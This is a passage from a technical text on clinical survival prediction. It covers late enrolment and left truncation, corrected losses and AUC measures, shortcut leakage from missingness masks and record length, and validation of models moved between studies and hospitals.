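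## Late enrolment and histories that start partway through

A missingness mask cannot mark the years before Study C's patients enrolled, and those years cause two problems. Some patients died before the registry could enrol them, which is left truncation. Those who enrolled have left-truncated histories, because their records start partway through their illness. Both problems differ from censoring, which cuts a record short at its end.

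| | Is the person in the data? | What is missing | Example from Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left truncation | No | Everything | A patient who died three years after onset, before the registry could enrol them |
| Left-truncated history | Yes | Everything before enrolment | A patient who enrolled five years after onset, with no earlier blood pressure readings |
| Censoring | Yes | Any event after the last contact | A patient who moved away, alive, nine years after onset |

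Morenz, Wolock and Carone (2024) point out in *Debiased machine learning for counterfactual survival functionals based on left-truncated right-censored data* that truncation, unlike censoring, affects who can join a study and over-represents people who go a long time without the event.

### Patients who died before enrolment

Suppose a disease has a severe form and a mild form, and 1,000 people develop each. The hazard of death is 0.20 a year for the severe form and 0.05 a year for the mild form, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−hazard × t). A registry enrols everyone still alive five years after onset and follows them until they die.

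| | Severe form | Mild form |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at onset | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients alive and enrolled after five years | 368 | 779 |
| Average years from enrolment to death | 5 | 20 |
| Average years from onset to death, enrolled patients | 10 | 25 |
| Hazard if the analyst counts years from onset | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| True hazard | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ten-year risk from the estimated hazard | 63% | 33% |
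| True ten-year risk | 86% | 39% |

The estimated hazard is deaths divided by years of follow-up, which for the severe form is 368 deaths in 3,680 patient-years, or 0.10 per year. Half of those years came before enrolment, when nobody in the data could have died. The severe form therefore looks 2.5 times as deadly as the mild form instead of 4 times, and its estimated ten-year risk of death is 63% instead of 86%. The estimate for the mild form is closer because most of its patients lived long enough to enrol.

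Other models make different errors with the same data. Nnet-survival, for example, is a network that estimates a separate hazard for each interval. Because the data contain no deaths in the first five years, it would set those hazards to zero, and a newly diagnosed patient would appear to be in no danger until year five. Its later hazards would be right, and its predicted ten-year risks would be 63% for the severe form and 22% for the mild form.

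A Cox model compares people only at the moments when somebody dies, so it would find the correct ratio of 4 here. It gives the wrong ratio if people enrol at different times and the model does not correct for this. Suppose half of the patients with each form could enrol at onset and the other half only after five years. The uncorrected model would count future enrollees as at risk from onset, giving 684 severe and 889 mild patients at onset, when the registry was following only 500 of each. The severe form would then appear 5.2 times as deadly at onset. Late enrolment can make a risk factor look too weak in one model and too strong in another.

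### Counting people from the day they enrol

The usual correction, risk-set adjustment, counts a patient as at risk only from enrolment. The 368 severe patients then contribute 1,840 patient-years and 368 deaths, which gives the true hazard of 0.20 per year.

Dividing each patient's likelihood by their chance of being included gives the same answer. If the hazard is a constant λ, a patient who enrolled five years after onset and died twelve years after onset has a likelihood of λe^(−12λ). Their chance of living long enough to enrol was e^(−5λ). Dividing the first by the second leaves λe^(−7λ), so only the seven years after enrolment count.

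Both calculations assume that the time of enrolment is unrelated to survival time. Suppose instead that patients with the mild form enrol at onset and patients with the severe form enrol five years later. Everyone observed in the first five years after onset then has the mild form, so the adjusted estimate of five-year risk for all patients is 22%, when the true figure is 43%.

Sondhi (2022), in *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation*, studied a database of American cancer patients that included people only once a laboratory had reported a genetic test of their tumour. Doctors may order the test late, when the disease has worsened and standard treatments have run out, so time to testing can be related to survival. Sondhi measured survival from the start of first treatment in 1,256 men with metastatic prostate cancer, counting each man as at risk only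 from his test. Median survival was 17.8 months (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 19.3).

The data allow a partial check of the assumption. Sondhi fitted a risk-set-adjusted Cox model with time to enrolment as a predictor and found that each month of delay before the test was associated with a statistically significant 1% higher hazard of death. After adjustment for age, race, year of diagnosis, type of clinic, tumour type and stage, the hazard ratio was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.01). Sondhi took this as evidence that enrolment was unrelated to survival among men who were alike in those respects.

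That weaker assumption is enough for a model that uses the same variables as predictors. Estimating average survival for all patients also requires a representative mix of patients, and the tested men differed from the rest. Sondhi therefore trained a classifier to distinguish them from men in a larger database that did not require a genetic test, and used its output to give more weight to the kinds of men the test requirement had left underrepresented. Median survival fell to 16.5 months (interval 15.5 to 17.8). This interval overlaps the unweighted one, so the correction was modest here. In simulations with a stronger link between enrolment and survival, risk-set adjustment alone was clearly biased, but the weighted version was not.

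The method fails if doctors order the test because of something missing from the database. Sondhi gives the example of a patient whose cancer progresses after treatment starts. The progression affects both the timing of the test and survival, but no one could record it at the start.

If all patients with the severe form enrol more than five years after onset, nobody with that form is observed during the first five years. Morenz and colleagues show that no method can then recover these patients' survival curve from onset without further assumptions. The worked example recovered it only by assuming a constant hazard. The data can still support predictions for patients who have already lived five years with the disease.

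### A corrected loss for neural networks

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, applied the division by the chance of inclusion to neural networks. As in DeepSurv, the network gives each patient a score z, and the patient's hazard is a baseline hazard multiplied by e^z. Let H(t) be the baseline hazard added up from onset to time t. The ordinary loss for a patient last seen at time T is

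e^z · H(T) − δz,

where δ is 1 if the patient died at T and 0 if they were censored. For simple late enrolment at time a, the corrected loss reduces to

e^z · (H(T) − H(a)) − δz.

The hazard from before enrolment drops out of the corrected loss, so this is risk-set adjustment again. If the mild form's hazard of 0.05 is the baseline in the worked example, the ordinary loss for the severe patients is lowest when e^z is 2, and the corrected loss is lowest when e^z is 4, the true hazard ratio.

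Zilberstein and colleagues tested the correction on semi-synthetic data, which combine real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes. For each of four datasets, they fitted a survival model, drew new event times from it and censored them at the original rate. They then removed patients according to their event times, at six levels from 0% to 86%. Because they had generated the outcomes, they knew every patient's true risk score and could measure each model's squared error on a test set from which nobody had been removed.

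On all four datasets, the error of linear Cox models and neural networks trained with the ordinary loss rose quickly as more patients were absent. The corrected loss reduced this error substantially for both types of model. When a neural network generated the simulated risks, the network trained with the corrected loss was the most accurate.

The table compares two ways of training the linear model with the corrected likelihood. The first is gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, here using the common algorithm Adam. The second is expectation maximisation (EM), an older method that repeatedly estimates how many absent patients each enrolled patient represents. Errors and times are averages over the six levels of removal.

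| Dataset | Patients | Predictors | Squared error, gradient | Squared error, EM | Time, gradient | Time, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart transplants (UNOS) | 59,570 | 95 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 2.1 s | 34.3 s |
| Hospital patients (SUPPORT) | 8,873 | 14 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Breast cancer (METABRIC) | 1,903 | 9 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Blood proteins and mortality (FLCHAIN) | 7,871 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 1.1 s | 1.4 s |

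On an enlarged transplant dataset with 750,000 records and 2,000 predictors, gradient training took about 25 seconds and EM about 43 minutes, with almost the same error. The corrected model's squared error still rose from 0.006 with no patients removed to 0.079 with 86% removed, which corresponds to typical errors of about 8% and 32% in a patient's hazard. The correction reduces bias, but it cannot recover the information lost with the missing patients.

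These tests were easier than a real merged cohort in one respect, because Zilberstein and colleagues gave the models the true baseline hazard and the exact rule for removing patients. The rule also selected patients differently from late enrolment, which removes those who die early. At the strongest setting, the rule kept 37% of the patients in the quarter with the shortest survival and 2% of those in the quarter with the longest.

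#### When the baseline is unknown

Zilberstein and colleagues proved that, for a linear Cox model with a known baseline hazard and unlimited data, the corrected loss has zero slope only at the true weights. Training that keeps moving downhill on this loss therefore ends at those weights. The proof does not cover neural networks.

The guarantee can fail when the model also has to learn the baseline hazard. For example, suppose a dataset contains only people who had the event within one year, and their events are spread evenly over that year. The data would look the same whether 10% or 90% of the population had the event, so they cannot determine the baseline.

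Zilberstein and colleagues also constructed two cases in which the data do determine the right answer but training can miss it. In one, the true hazard ratio between two groups is 3, but the loss has a false minimum at a ratio between 2 and 3 with a wrongly shaped baseline. Training that reaches this point stops, because any small change to the ratio or the baseline increases the loss. In the other, the true ratio is 2, but when the baseline is fitted as well as possible, the loss is the same for every ratio of 1 or less. Training that starts in that range therefore gets no indication of which way to move the ratio.

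These two cases show that the failures can happen, but not that they are common. Both include only people whose event came before a cut-off. For ordinary late enrolment with recorded entry dates, a Cox model with risk-set adjustment does not need a known baseline.

### Several entry rules in one pool

Merging studies can combine several kinds of selection. Zilberstein and colleagues account for this by assuming that people are included if their events fall in any of several separate intervals, with a different chance of inclusion for each interval.

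Suppose researchers merge the registry from the worked example, which enrols patients who survive five years, with a hospital audit of everyone who died within two years of onset. Neither source includes patients who died between years two and five. The merged data contain 70% of patients with the severe form (33% from the audit and 37% from the registry) and 87% of those with the mild form, so they still under-represent the severe form.

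If the registry enrols only a tenth of the survivors, the pool contains 37% of the severe patients and 17% of the mild ones, so the severe form is now over-represented. The direction of the bias depends on how thoroughly each study recruited, and the corrected loss needs those recruitment rates as inputs.

Merging can also help, because a study that enrolled people at diagnosis supplies data on the early years that Study C lacks. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest taking the baseline hazard from a large registry when a smaller study has better measurements. This works only if both groups of patients have the same baseline hazard. MESA's event rates were well below those of the older cardiovascular cohorts, so pooled studies may not meet that condition.

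### Accuracy measures that allow for late enrolment

A test set with late enrolment can give a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy even if the model is correct. For survival data, the AUC at ten years compares people who had the event within ten years with people who had not. In the worked example, a model that uses only each patient's form of the disease would have an AUC of 0.75 among all 2,000 patients but 0.70 among the enrolled patients. The AUC is lower because many of the patients with severe disease who died early, and whom the model would have ranked correctly, are missing from the enrolled group.

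Li, Acharjee and colleagues (2025) developed corrected versions of the AUC in *Cumulative/Dynamic Time-Dependent ROC Analysis for Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Data*. Their most reliable method gives each person who had the event a weight equal to one divided by the chance that somebody with an event at that time would be in the data and still under follow-up. Early events are rare in such data, so they get large weights. The method then compares people who had the event with those under observation and event-free at the chosen time.

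A basic version assumes that enrolment is unrelated to the outcome and the predictors. A conditional version uses a Cox model to estimate the chance of inclusion from a person's characteristics. Li and colleagues tested both in simulations. The table gives the average error in the AUC, relative to its true value, for 600 enrolled people at roughly the median event time.

| What enrolment time depended on | No correction | Basic correction | Conditional correction |
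|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.024 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| The predictors, in the way the Cox model assumes | −0.040 | −0.049 | −0.007 |
| The predictors, in some other way | +0.012 | −0.048 | −0.052 |

Across all simulations, ignoring late enrolment changed the AUC by as much as −0.07 or +0.05. Shifts of that size are larger than most differences between prediction models in the earlier comparisons. But the last row shows that a correction can be worse than no correction when the model of enrolment is wrong.

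Li and colleagues applied the measures to 7,838 American patients aged 60 to 75 with kidney failure. Survival time was measured from the start of dialysis, but the database included patients only once they joined the transplant waiting list, up to two years later, so it omits people who died in between. A Cox model based on age, sex, race and ethnicity, body mass index, diabetes and a blood protein had an AUC between 0.5 and 0.7 for death at one to nine years.

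That study also had incomplete histories. Staff measured body mass index and the blood protein when the patient joined the waiting list, not when dialysis began. Li and colleagues warn that this may make the model look better than it is. A doctor making a prediction at the start of dialysis would not have those later values.

### Choosing when the clock starts

Li and colleagues note that late entry can result from the researchers' choice of time axis. A person who joins a study at age 60 enters at time zero if the clock starts at enrolment, and 60 years late if it starts at birth.

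| Clock starts at | Who enters late | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Nobody | The model mixes patients at different stages of disease |
| Onset or diagnosis | Everyone who enrolled afterwards | The study needs the date of onset, and may have followed few patients through the early years |
| Birth | Everyone | People of the same age may have had the disease for different lengths of time |

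Measuring time from enrolment is the easiest choice because it needs no correction for late entry, but the resulting risks apply only to people at a similar stage of disease. Suppose the hazard of death is 0.20 a year for the first five years of a disease and 0.08 afterwards. Patients who enrol after the first five years have a ten-year risk of 55% from enrolment. A newly diagnosed patient has a ten-year risk of 75%, but a model trained on the enrolled patients would predict 55%.

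Enrolment means something different in each study of a merged cohort. In Study B it is the day a volunteer from the general population agreed to take part, and in Study C it is a visit some years into an illness. Measuring time from birth avoids comparing a 45-year-old with a 75-year-old just because both joined a study two years ago. This suits Study B better than Study C, where time since onset may matter more than age.

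#### Counting back from the event

A hospital record can begin at any point in a person's life or illness, so in *Deep Survival Analysis*, Ranganath, Perotte and colleagues (2016) looked for a method that needs no common starting point. They divided each record into months and paired every month with the time left until the patient's first diagnosis of coronary heart disease. If the hospital never recorded a diagnosis, the model used only the fact that any diagnosis came after the last visit. This pairing aligns patients by their diagnosis rather than by their first visit.

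The model represents each month by a short list of hidden numbers, which generate both that month's measurements and the time to the event. It can therefore make a prediction from whatever measurements a month contains, without first filling in missing values. This mattered because only 11.8% of the patients had even one month in which blood pressure and both types of cholesterol were all recorded.

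Ranganath and colleagues used records of 313,000 adults at a New York hospital and tested their model on 25,000 of them. Its C-index was 73.1%, compared with 65.6% for the Framingham score, an older risk calculator based on a few standard risk factors.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of counting back from the event, because the model also had thousands of diagnosis codes and medication orders, and the researchers did not test the same network with a conventional clock. The model treats a patient's months as interchangeable, so it ignores the order of events. It also assumes a hazard that starts at zero in every month and rises steadily, so the estimate of immediate risk returns to zero at each new visit.

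This alignment also does not correct for the exclusion of people who died before their records could qualify. The study required at least five months with some data, so a patient who died three months after their first visit could not be included.

### What a record that starts at enrolment leaves out

Patients who enrol late have incomplete histories. Suppose two Study C patients both have a biomarker value of 4.0 at their first visit. One developed the disease a year earlier, and their value has doubled since. The other has been stable at 4.0 for ten years. Their records look the same, even though their risks may be very different.

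The records may also lack past exposure, such as thirty years of smoking that ended shortly before enrolment. Earlier treatment can be missing too, so a normal blood pressure reading may mean that the patient never had high blood pressure, or that ten years of drugs have controlled it.

A single variable, such as date of diagnosis or past smoking, would restore much of this information. Harmonising tends to remove such variables, because researchers studying the general population have no reason to record when the disease covered by a registry began.

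Recurrent networks usually start every patient with the same hidden state, whether the person is in the tenth year of an illness or became ill last week. The time column also starts at zero for both.

#### Filling in the years before enrolment

If the grid starts at onset, a Study C patient who enrolled in year five has empty cells in years 0 to 4. The zero-order hold cannot fill them because there is no earlier value to carry forward, so the patient's early history depends on which other method the pipeline uses. Suppose the patient's first biomarker value is 4.0 and the training average is 2.5. Filling with the average gives 2.5 for five years and then a jump to 4.0 at enrolment. Copying the first value backwards gives 4.0 for all five years. If the true biomarker climbed steadily from 2.0, as it may have, both methods miss the rise.

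A mask can mark the invented cells, but it also reveals survival, because anyone with five empty years at the start of their record lived for at least five years after onset. If the loss counts those years as time at risk, the network can learn to predict that these patients survive years 0 to 4. This pattern cannot improve predictions for a newly diagnosed patient, who has no empty years. Starting each record at enrolment, and entering time since onset as an ordinary predictor, avoids both the invented values and this leak.

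#### Record length as a clue to the study

The length of a record can identify the study it came from. Suppose a team merges Study A, which began in 2005, with Study B, which began in 1990, and makes predictions as of 2010. Study A's participants have five years of history and a 20% event rate, while Study B's have twenty years and a 5% event rate. A network trained on both could learn that a long record means a low risk. It could then underestimate the risk of a clinic patient who has a twenty-year record because they have been ill for twenty years.

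Some of the link between record length and risk is real. In the worked example, half of the patients have the severe form at onset, but only 32% of the survivors have it after five years and 18% after ten. A patient who has lived ten years with the disease therefore probably has the mild form. The network should learn this from the time since onset, which means the same thing in every study, rather than from the length of the record, which depends on when the study began.

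Randomly shortening histories during training, much as SHIFT hides random genes, would weaken the link between a record's length and the study it came from. Like thinning visits, it would not remove the link entirely, because the longest histories would still come from the oldest studies.

#### Survivors' measurements

Late enrolment also distorts the measurements a study does have. Su and Wang (2012), in *Modeling Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Survival Data with Longitudinal Covariates*, simulated patients whose marker averaged 2.0 at the start and then rose, with higher values increasing the hazard. Many patients with high values died before enrolling, so the estimated starting average among the 200 who did enrol was about 1.75.

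Su and Wang's method still recovered the marker's effect on survival, with an average estimate of 0.99 against a true value of 1. When they made the measurement errors much larger, the estimate fell to 0.92. The method could not recover the true starting average, because the data describe only the patients who lived to enrol. Su and Wang conclude that recovering it would take strong assumptions that researchers may be unable to check.

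The method was also applied to an Italian study of 448 people with HIV, which excluded anyone who had already developed AIDS at recruitment. The data included 4,442 counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A fall of one unit in the logarithm of the count was associated with a 78% higher risk of AIDS. By the same reasoning as in the simulation, the average count in such a study probably makes early infection look milder than it is.

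If a pipeline fills missing biomarker values with Study C's average, newly diagnosed patients elsewhere in the pool receive a value typical of survivors. The error is largest for the biomarkers that best predict early death.

### How far back to look

Researchers working with routine records often use a look-back window to identify new cases of an illness. For example, they might count a diabetes entry as a new case if the person has no other record of diabetes in the previous three years. If the window is short, they can mistake existing conditions for new ones.

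Suppose 100 people in a database have had diabetes for years, and each has a 40% chance each year that a doctor records it. Another 10 people develop diabetes each year, and a doctor records it at once. The table shows how many new cases an analyst would count in the first year after the window.

| Look-back window | Old cases counted as new | True new cases | Share that are old |
|---|---|---|---|
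| None | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 1 year | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| 3 years | 9 | 10 | 46% |
| 5 years | 3 | 10 | 24% |

A network trained with no window would learn the risks of "new" diabetes mostly from people who have had the disease for years. If complications become more common with time, it would overestimate the risk for someone whose diabetes really is new.

A longer window reduces this error but discards data. A cohort's record starts at enrolment, so with a five-year window, predictions start five years after enrolment and cover only people who are still event-free. If Study A's yearly hazard is constant, about 210 of its 400 events happen in the first five years, and the window excludes them all. The window therefore introduces left truncation into a study that had none. The model of Zhou and colleagues, which used ten years of visits to predict the following ten, also applies only to people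 who reach the tenth year without an event.

Using whatever history each person has avoids that loss, but the look-back period then differs between studies. A diagnosis labelled "new" would mean the first in twenty years for one participant and the first since last spring for another.

### Removing earlier mammograms

In *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation*, Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models trained on screening histories have to work without them. The two networks they studied, LoMaR and VMRA, predict a woman's risk of breast cancer from her current mammogram and earlier ones. Clinics often lack the earlier images because the woman is attending her first screening, has missed some rounds or changed providers, or has images stored at another institution.

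Karimian and colleagues trained both networks on full screening histories from one cohort, CSAW-CC, then tested them with the current mammogram and at most four, three, two, one or none of the earlier ones. They measured how well the networks ranked women's risk of cancer within four and five years, using the part of the AUC where no more than 10% of healthy women get a false alarm. Accuracy declined as the networks were given fewer earlier examinations, and it declined most for predictions further into the future.

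Hiding earlier examinations changes neither the women nor their current images, so the decline is fairly clearly due to the missing history. Part of it may reflect lost information about how a breast has changed, and part may arise because a network trained on sequences uses a single image badly. Hiding the images cannot show how much each contributes.

Karimian and colleagues propose SEM-HD, which changes how the network uses a single image. During training, one set of networks learns from the full histories. Another network receives only the current mammogram and learns to predict compact summaries of the earlier ones and the risks the first set estimated. In use, SEM-HD needs only the current mammogram.

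In three screening cohorts, SEM-HD ranked women better than the original networks without histories, and closed much of the gap to the same networks with full histories. Masking the missing examinations or filling them in by simple rules did not produce the same gains.

The predicted summaries also fill in a missing past, but unlike an average or a copied value, they come from a network trained on women whose earlier images were available. They cannot contain anything about a particular woman that is absent from her current mammogram. If two women have identical images today, but one woman's shadow appeared last year and the other's has been there for a decade, SEM-HD gives them the same history and the same risk.

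## How testing can hide or reveal unreliable predictions

A network that has learned to recognise which study a patient came from can pass a test on patients it has never seen, as long as they come from the same studies. The most common test has this weakness because researchers pool the studies, train on a random four-fifths of the participants and report the AUC for the rest.

In the invented pool, a random fifth would contain about 400 people from Study A, 1,200 from Study B and 400 from Study C. Study B's participants would still lack the biomarker, Study A's would still have yearly visits, and Study C's would still have enrolled years into their disease. A model that predicts 20%, 5% and 10% for the three studies would again have an AUC of 0.67. Its average prediction would match the event rate, both overall and in each study, although it gives every patient in a study the same prediction.

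Resampling has the same limitation. Mi and colleagues recommend drawing many random samples from the data, filling in missing values separately within each one, and measuring how much better each sample's model does on its own sample than on the original data. Filling in the values before resampling would leak information from the test records into training. Subtracting the average difference corrects the AUC for overfitting, which in their worked example lowers it from 0.722 to 0.717. But every sample contains people from all the studies, so the correction cannot detect whether a model relies on differences between studies.

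A random split can also hide a leak that researchers create when they build the records. Suppose Study A's follow-up ended in December 2015, and a team cuts each record at the event for people who had one and at the study's end date for everyone else. Any record that stops before December 2015 then belongs to someone who had the event or dropped out, so a network that receives dates or record lengths can use them to predict the outcome. Its test AUC could be close to 1, because the team cut the test records by the same rule. In a clinic, every record ends on the day of the prediction, so where it ends no longer shows whether the person had the event. To prevent the leak, the team has to fix the time of prediction first, for example five years after enrolment, and use only what was known by then.

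### What a pooled AUC measures

Of the 8.19 million pairs of people behind the invented pool's AUC, only 2.71 million (33%) compare two people in the same study. The pooled AUC is therefore

0.33 × AUC for same-study pairs + 0.67 × AUC for different-study pairs.

Two very different models can have the same pooled AUC.

| Model | Same-study pairs | Different-study pairs | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
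| Recognises the study and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Uses patients' own risk factors | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A doctor choosing which of a clinic's patients to treat needs a model that ranks patients correctly within that clinic. A model tested on merged cohorts can have a high pooled AUC only because it assigns higher risks to patients from studies with higher event rates. Reporting the AUC separately for each study reveals this problem. An AUC near 0.5 within the studies counts as failure, even if the pooled AUC is high.

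Calibration also needs checking for each pattern of missing values within each study. In the example where 200 people in Study A skipped the biomarker test, a model that receives only the mask appears well calibrated when people are grouped by pattern alone, because its predictions of 6% and 14% match the pooled event rates. It is miscalibrated within Study A, where the corresponding rates are 30% and 19%.

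A group fails the test if its average prediction lies outside the 95% confidence interval for its event rate. The test is weak for small groups. Among 100 people with a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will usually fall between 4% and 16%, so a group can pass even if its predictions are off by several percentage points.

### Holding out a whole study

Leave-one-study-out validation trains the model on all studies but one, tests it on the study left out, and repeats this for each study. The averages used to fill in missing values, the scaling of each variable and the decision about when to stop training must be based only on the training studies. The table shows how a model performs when its only input is whether the biomarker was measured.

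| Study held out | Event rate in training, with biomarker | Event rate in training, without biomarker | Average prediction for the held-out study | Its event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 15% | Nobody | About 15% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10% |

In the held-out studies, every prediction is wrong by about ten points, and the AUC within each study is 0.5. In the random split, the same model shows no error when the analyst checks calibration by pattern.

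A model's AUC can stay stable on new data even when the model transfers poorly, because some groups of patients are easier to rank than others. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) give an example from the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained on the eICU hospitals seemed to transfer perfectly, with an AUC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV patients reached 0.824 on the same test. They therefore recommend also training a model on the outside data if there are enough patients, as was done for DeepJoint in the comparison of weekday and weekend patients. If the original model does much worse than this local model, that counts as a failure to transfer.

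Holding out studies works better when there are many of them. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) found that cross-validation across many hospitals in eICU gave a reasonable estimate of performance in new ones. A pool of three studies gives only three results, which are weak evidence of performance in a fourth. Even with ten training cohorts, the prostate biopsy study had median errors below three points when each was held out in turn, but errors of up to 13 points in an eleventh. The method also cannot detect a practice that all the studies share, such as monitoring sicker patients more closely.

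### Changing the records but not the patients

Holding out a study changes both the patients and the recording, so it can show that a model fails without showing why. Other tests change only the recording.

The simplest test is a mask-only baseline, which is the same network trained on the masks and measurement times without any measured values. If its AUC is close to the full model's, the values may be adding little. The analyst should also calculate the baseline's AUC within each study. A pooled AUC of 0.67 with 0.5 inside every study means that the mask identifies the study, whereas an AUC well above 0.5 inside a study means that the gaps are related to patients' health or to doctors' decisions. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found gaps related to health or doctors' decisions in hospital records, where feature selection rated the presence of a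 laboratory test as more predictive than its result.

A strong baseline shows that the mask contains useful information, but the finished network may not use it. To check, an analyst can shuffle the masks across the pooled test set, giving each person someone else's mask and leaving the values unchanged. A large drop in AUC means that the network relies on the mask. Shuffling only within each study preserves information about which study a person belongs to but breaks the link between the mask and that person's health. If the AUC falls only when masks move between studies, the network was using the mask to identify the study.

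The analyst can also set every entry of the mask to 1, as if a clinic had run every test, or to 0, as if it had run none. These changes create records that could not exist, such as one with a filled-in average marked as a measured value. These unrealistic records may cause some of the drop in performance, so a poor result is a reason to investigate further.

A cleaner test is to delete real values and then rebuild the record. The pipeline fills the new gaps and recalculates the mask and the time column, so the altered record looks like one that a different study could have produced. Individual predictions may move closer together because the network has less information, but the average prediction should stay near the group's event rate because the patients' health hasn't changed. The table shows how networks that rely on one clue to which study a record came from would fail. The last row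 uses the earlier example in which Study B began in 1990, Study A began in 2005, and the predictions date from 2010.

| Change to the test records | People | Event rate | Average prediction before | Average prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all biomarker values | Studies A and C | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Keep one visit every two years | Study A | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Keep one visit every four years | Study A | 20% | 20% | 5% |
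| Keep only the last five years of history | Study B | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The acceptable shift in predicted risk depends on the decision. American cholesterol guidance sets treatment thresholds at 3% and 5%, so a shift of even two percentage points could change who receives a drug.

A fall in AUC is harder to interpret because a shorter record contains less information. Comparing the network with one trained on similarly shortened records separates the fall caused by missing information from the fall caused by an unfamiliar format. If the second network does much better on the same records, the first has failed the test. Cutting off early history does not add people who died before enrolment to the data, so an AUC for newly diagnosed patients also needs the corrections for late entry.

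Masks can help in training even if a model should not use them later. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models*, predicted when patients would start vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Features showing how recently staff had taken measurements improved predictions in the original hospital. Models also transferred better if they included these features in training and dropped them at validation. This may be because the features captured the effect of local testing habits, which would otherwise have influenced the weights on the measured values.

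### Why random deletion is the easiest test

Many papers test a method for missing data by deleting values at random. *Imputation of Clinical Covariates in Time Series* (Bertsimas, Orfanoudaki and Pawlowski, 2018) used the ten most recent Framingham Heart Study examinations of 1,107 people, with 13 variables at each, and deleted between 10% and 50% of the values completely at random. Its method, med.impute, fills each gap using similar participants and the same person's other examinations, with more weight on examinations close in time.

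With half the values deleted, med.impute had an average error of 0.343, compared with 0.509 for the next best method. A logistic regression predicting ten-year stroke risk had an AUC of 0.848 when it used data filled in by med.impute, compared with 0.768 when missing values were replaced with the average. This is good evidence for using a person's own history when values are lost by accident.

The test is easy because almost everyone still has the variable recorded at some examination. A variable with half its values deleted at random is missing from all ten examinations for only about one person in a thousand, whereas Study B's biomarker is missing from every examination of every person. When Bertsimas and colleagues kept only one examination per person, med.impute became identical to an older method, so its advantage came entirely from values at other examinations, which a study that never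 measured the variable does not have.

Random deletion also makes the gaps unrelated to the outcome, so a network cannot learn a misleading shortcut from them, and a mask-only baseline would have an AUC of 0.5. All the data came from one study that examined people every two years, so the test did not include a change of schedule. Participants also needed at least ten examinations, which excluded anyone who died or left before the tenth. A harder test would delete a variable from a whole study, or mostly from its healthier participants, and then evaluate the model on people who had been measured differently.

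### Moving models between hospitals

Hospital data provide the largest tests of transfer, although they cannot separate recording habits from other differences as cleanly as deliberate deletion does.

#### A hidden hospital system

*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, which asked teams to predict sepsis hour by hour in intensive care. The organisers published the records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, A and B. They kept the records of 24,819 others for testing, including some from a third system, C, whose data the teams never saw. They scored 430 entries from 88 teams.

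The main score rewarded warnings from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it, and penalised missed cases and false alarms. A perfect algorithm scored 1 and one that never raised an alarm scored 0. Algorithms generally did much better in A and B than in C. They ranked almost the same by this score in A and B (correlation 0.949), but their ranking in C was unrelated to either (−0.033 with A and 0.013 with B). A team could not have used results from the two familiar systems to predict which algorithm would do best in C.

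Rankings by AUC transferred well, with correlations of 0.938 between A and C and 0.947 between B and C. The two results are compatible because the main score, unlike the AUC, depends on the alarm threshold. If a model's predicted risks were all too high or too low in C, its alarms would be wrong even though it still ordered patients the same way. A shift in calibration would explain the pattern, but the published correlations are not enough to show that one occurred.

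Reyna and colleagues say that algorithms did worse in hospital system C particularly if they encoded one system's data collection habits. Most clinical variables had similar distributions in the three systems, which fits that explanation. However, the challenge organizers did not rerun the entries with altered masks or measurement times, so the size of the effect is unknown.

#### Four intensive care databases

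Rockenschaub and colleagues combined 334,812 intensive care stays from databases in the Netherlands (AUMCdb), Switzerland (HiRID) and the United States (eICU and MIMIC-IV), of which 311,400 remained after exclusions. They put 52 variables on an hourly grid and filled gaps with the last measured value, or with the training-data average if there was no earlier measurement. They also added a mask marking which values were missing. Neural networks predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

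When a kidney injury network trained on AUMCdb was tested on eICU, its AUC fell by 0.21. Training on three databases and testing on the fourth usually did about as well as training on the best single database, but not as well as training on the fourth database's own data. For deaths in HiRID, the AUC was 0.791 after training on the other three databases and 0.842 after training on HiRID's own data. For kidney injury in HiRID, the corresponding AUCs were 0.683 and 0.826.

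Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to make networks transfer better, and none consistently beat ordinary training. One raised the AUC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in the other three databases. MLDG, the best existing method in Kim and colleagues' experiment on artificially altered sensor data, reduced the AUC for kidney injury in eICU from 0.804 to 0.743, so a method that improves predictions on such data may not improve them in hospitals.

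The pooled models often overestimated risk in the database they had not seen. Differences in event rates probably explain part of this, since 5.5% of eligible patients died in eICU and 15.8% in AUMCdb. The databases also recorded sepsis differently. HiRID and eICU had little information on laboratory cultures, so the researchers identified suspected infection there from antibiotics alone. They excluded 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis analysis because those hospitals had no recorded cases. The results show that the common pipeline of held values and a mask can transfer badly, but they don't separate the effects of the two because every model received both.

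#### A sepsis alert in use

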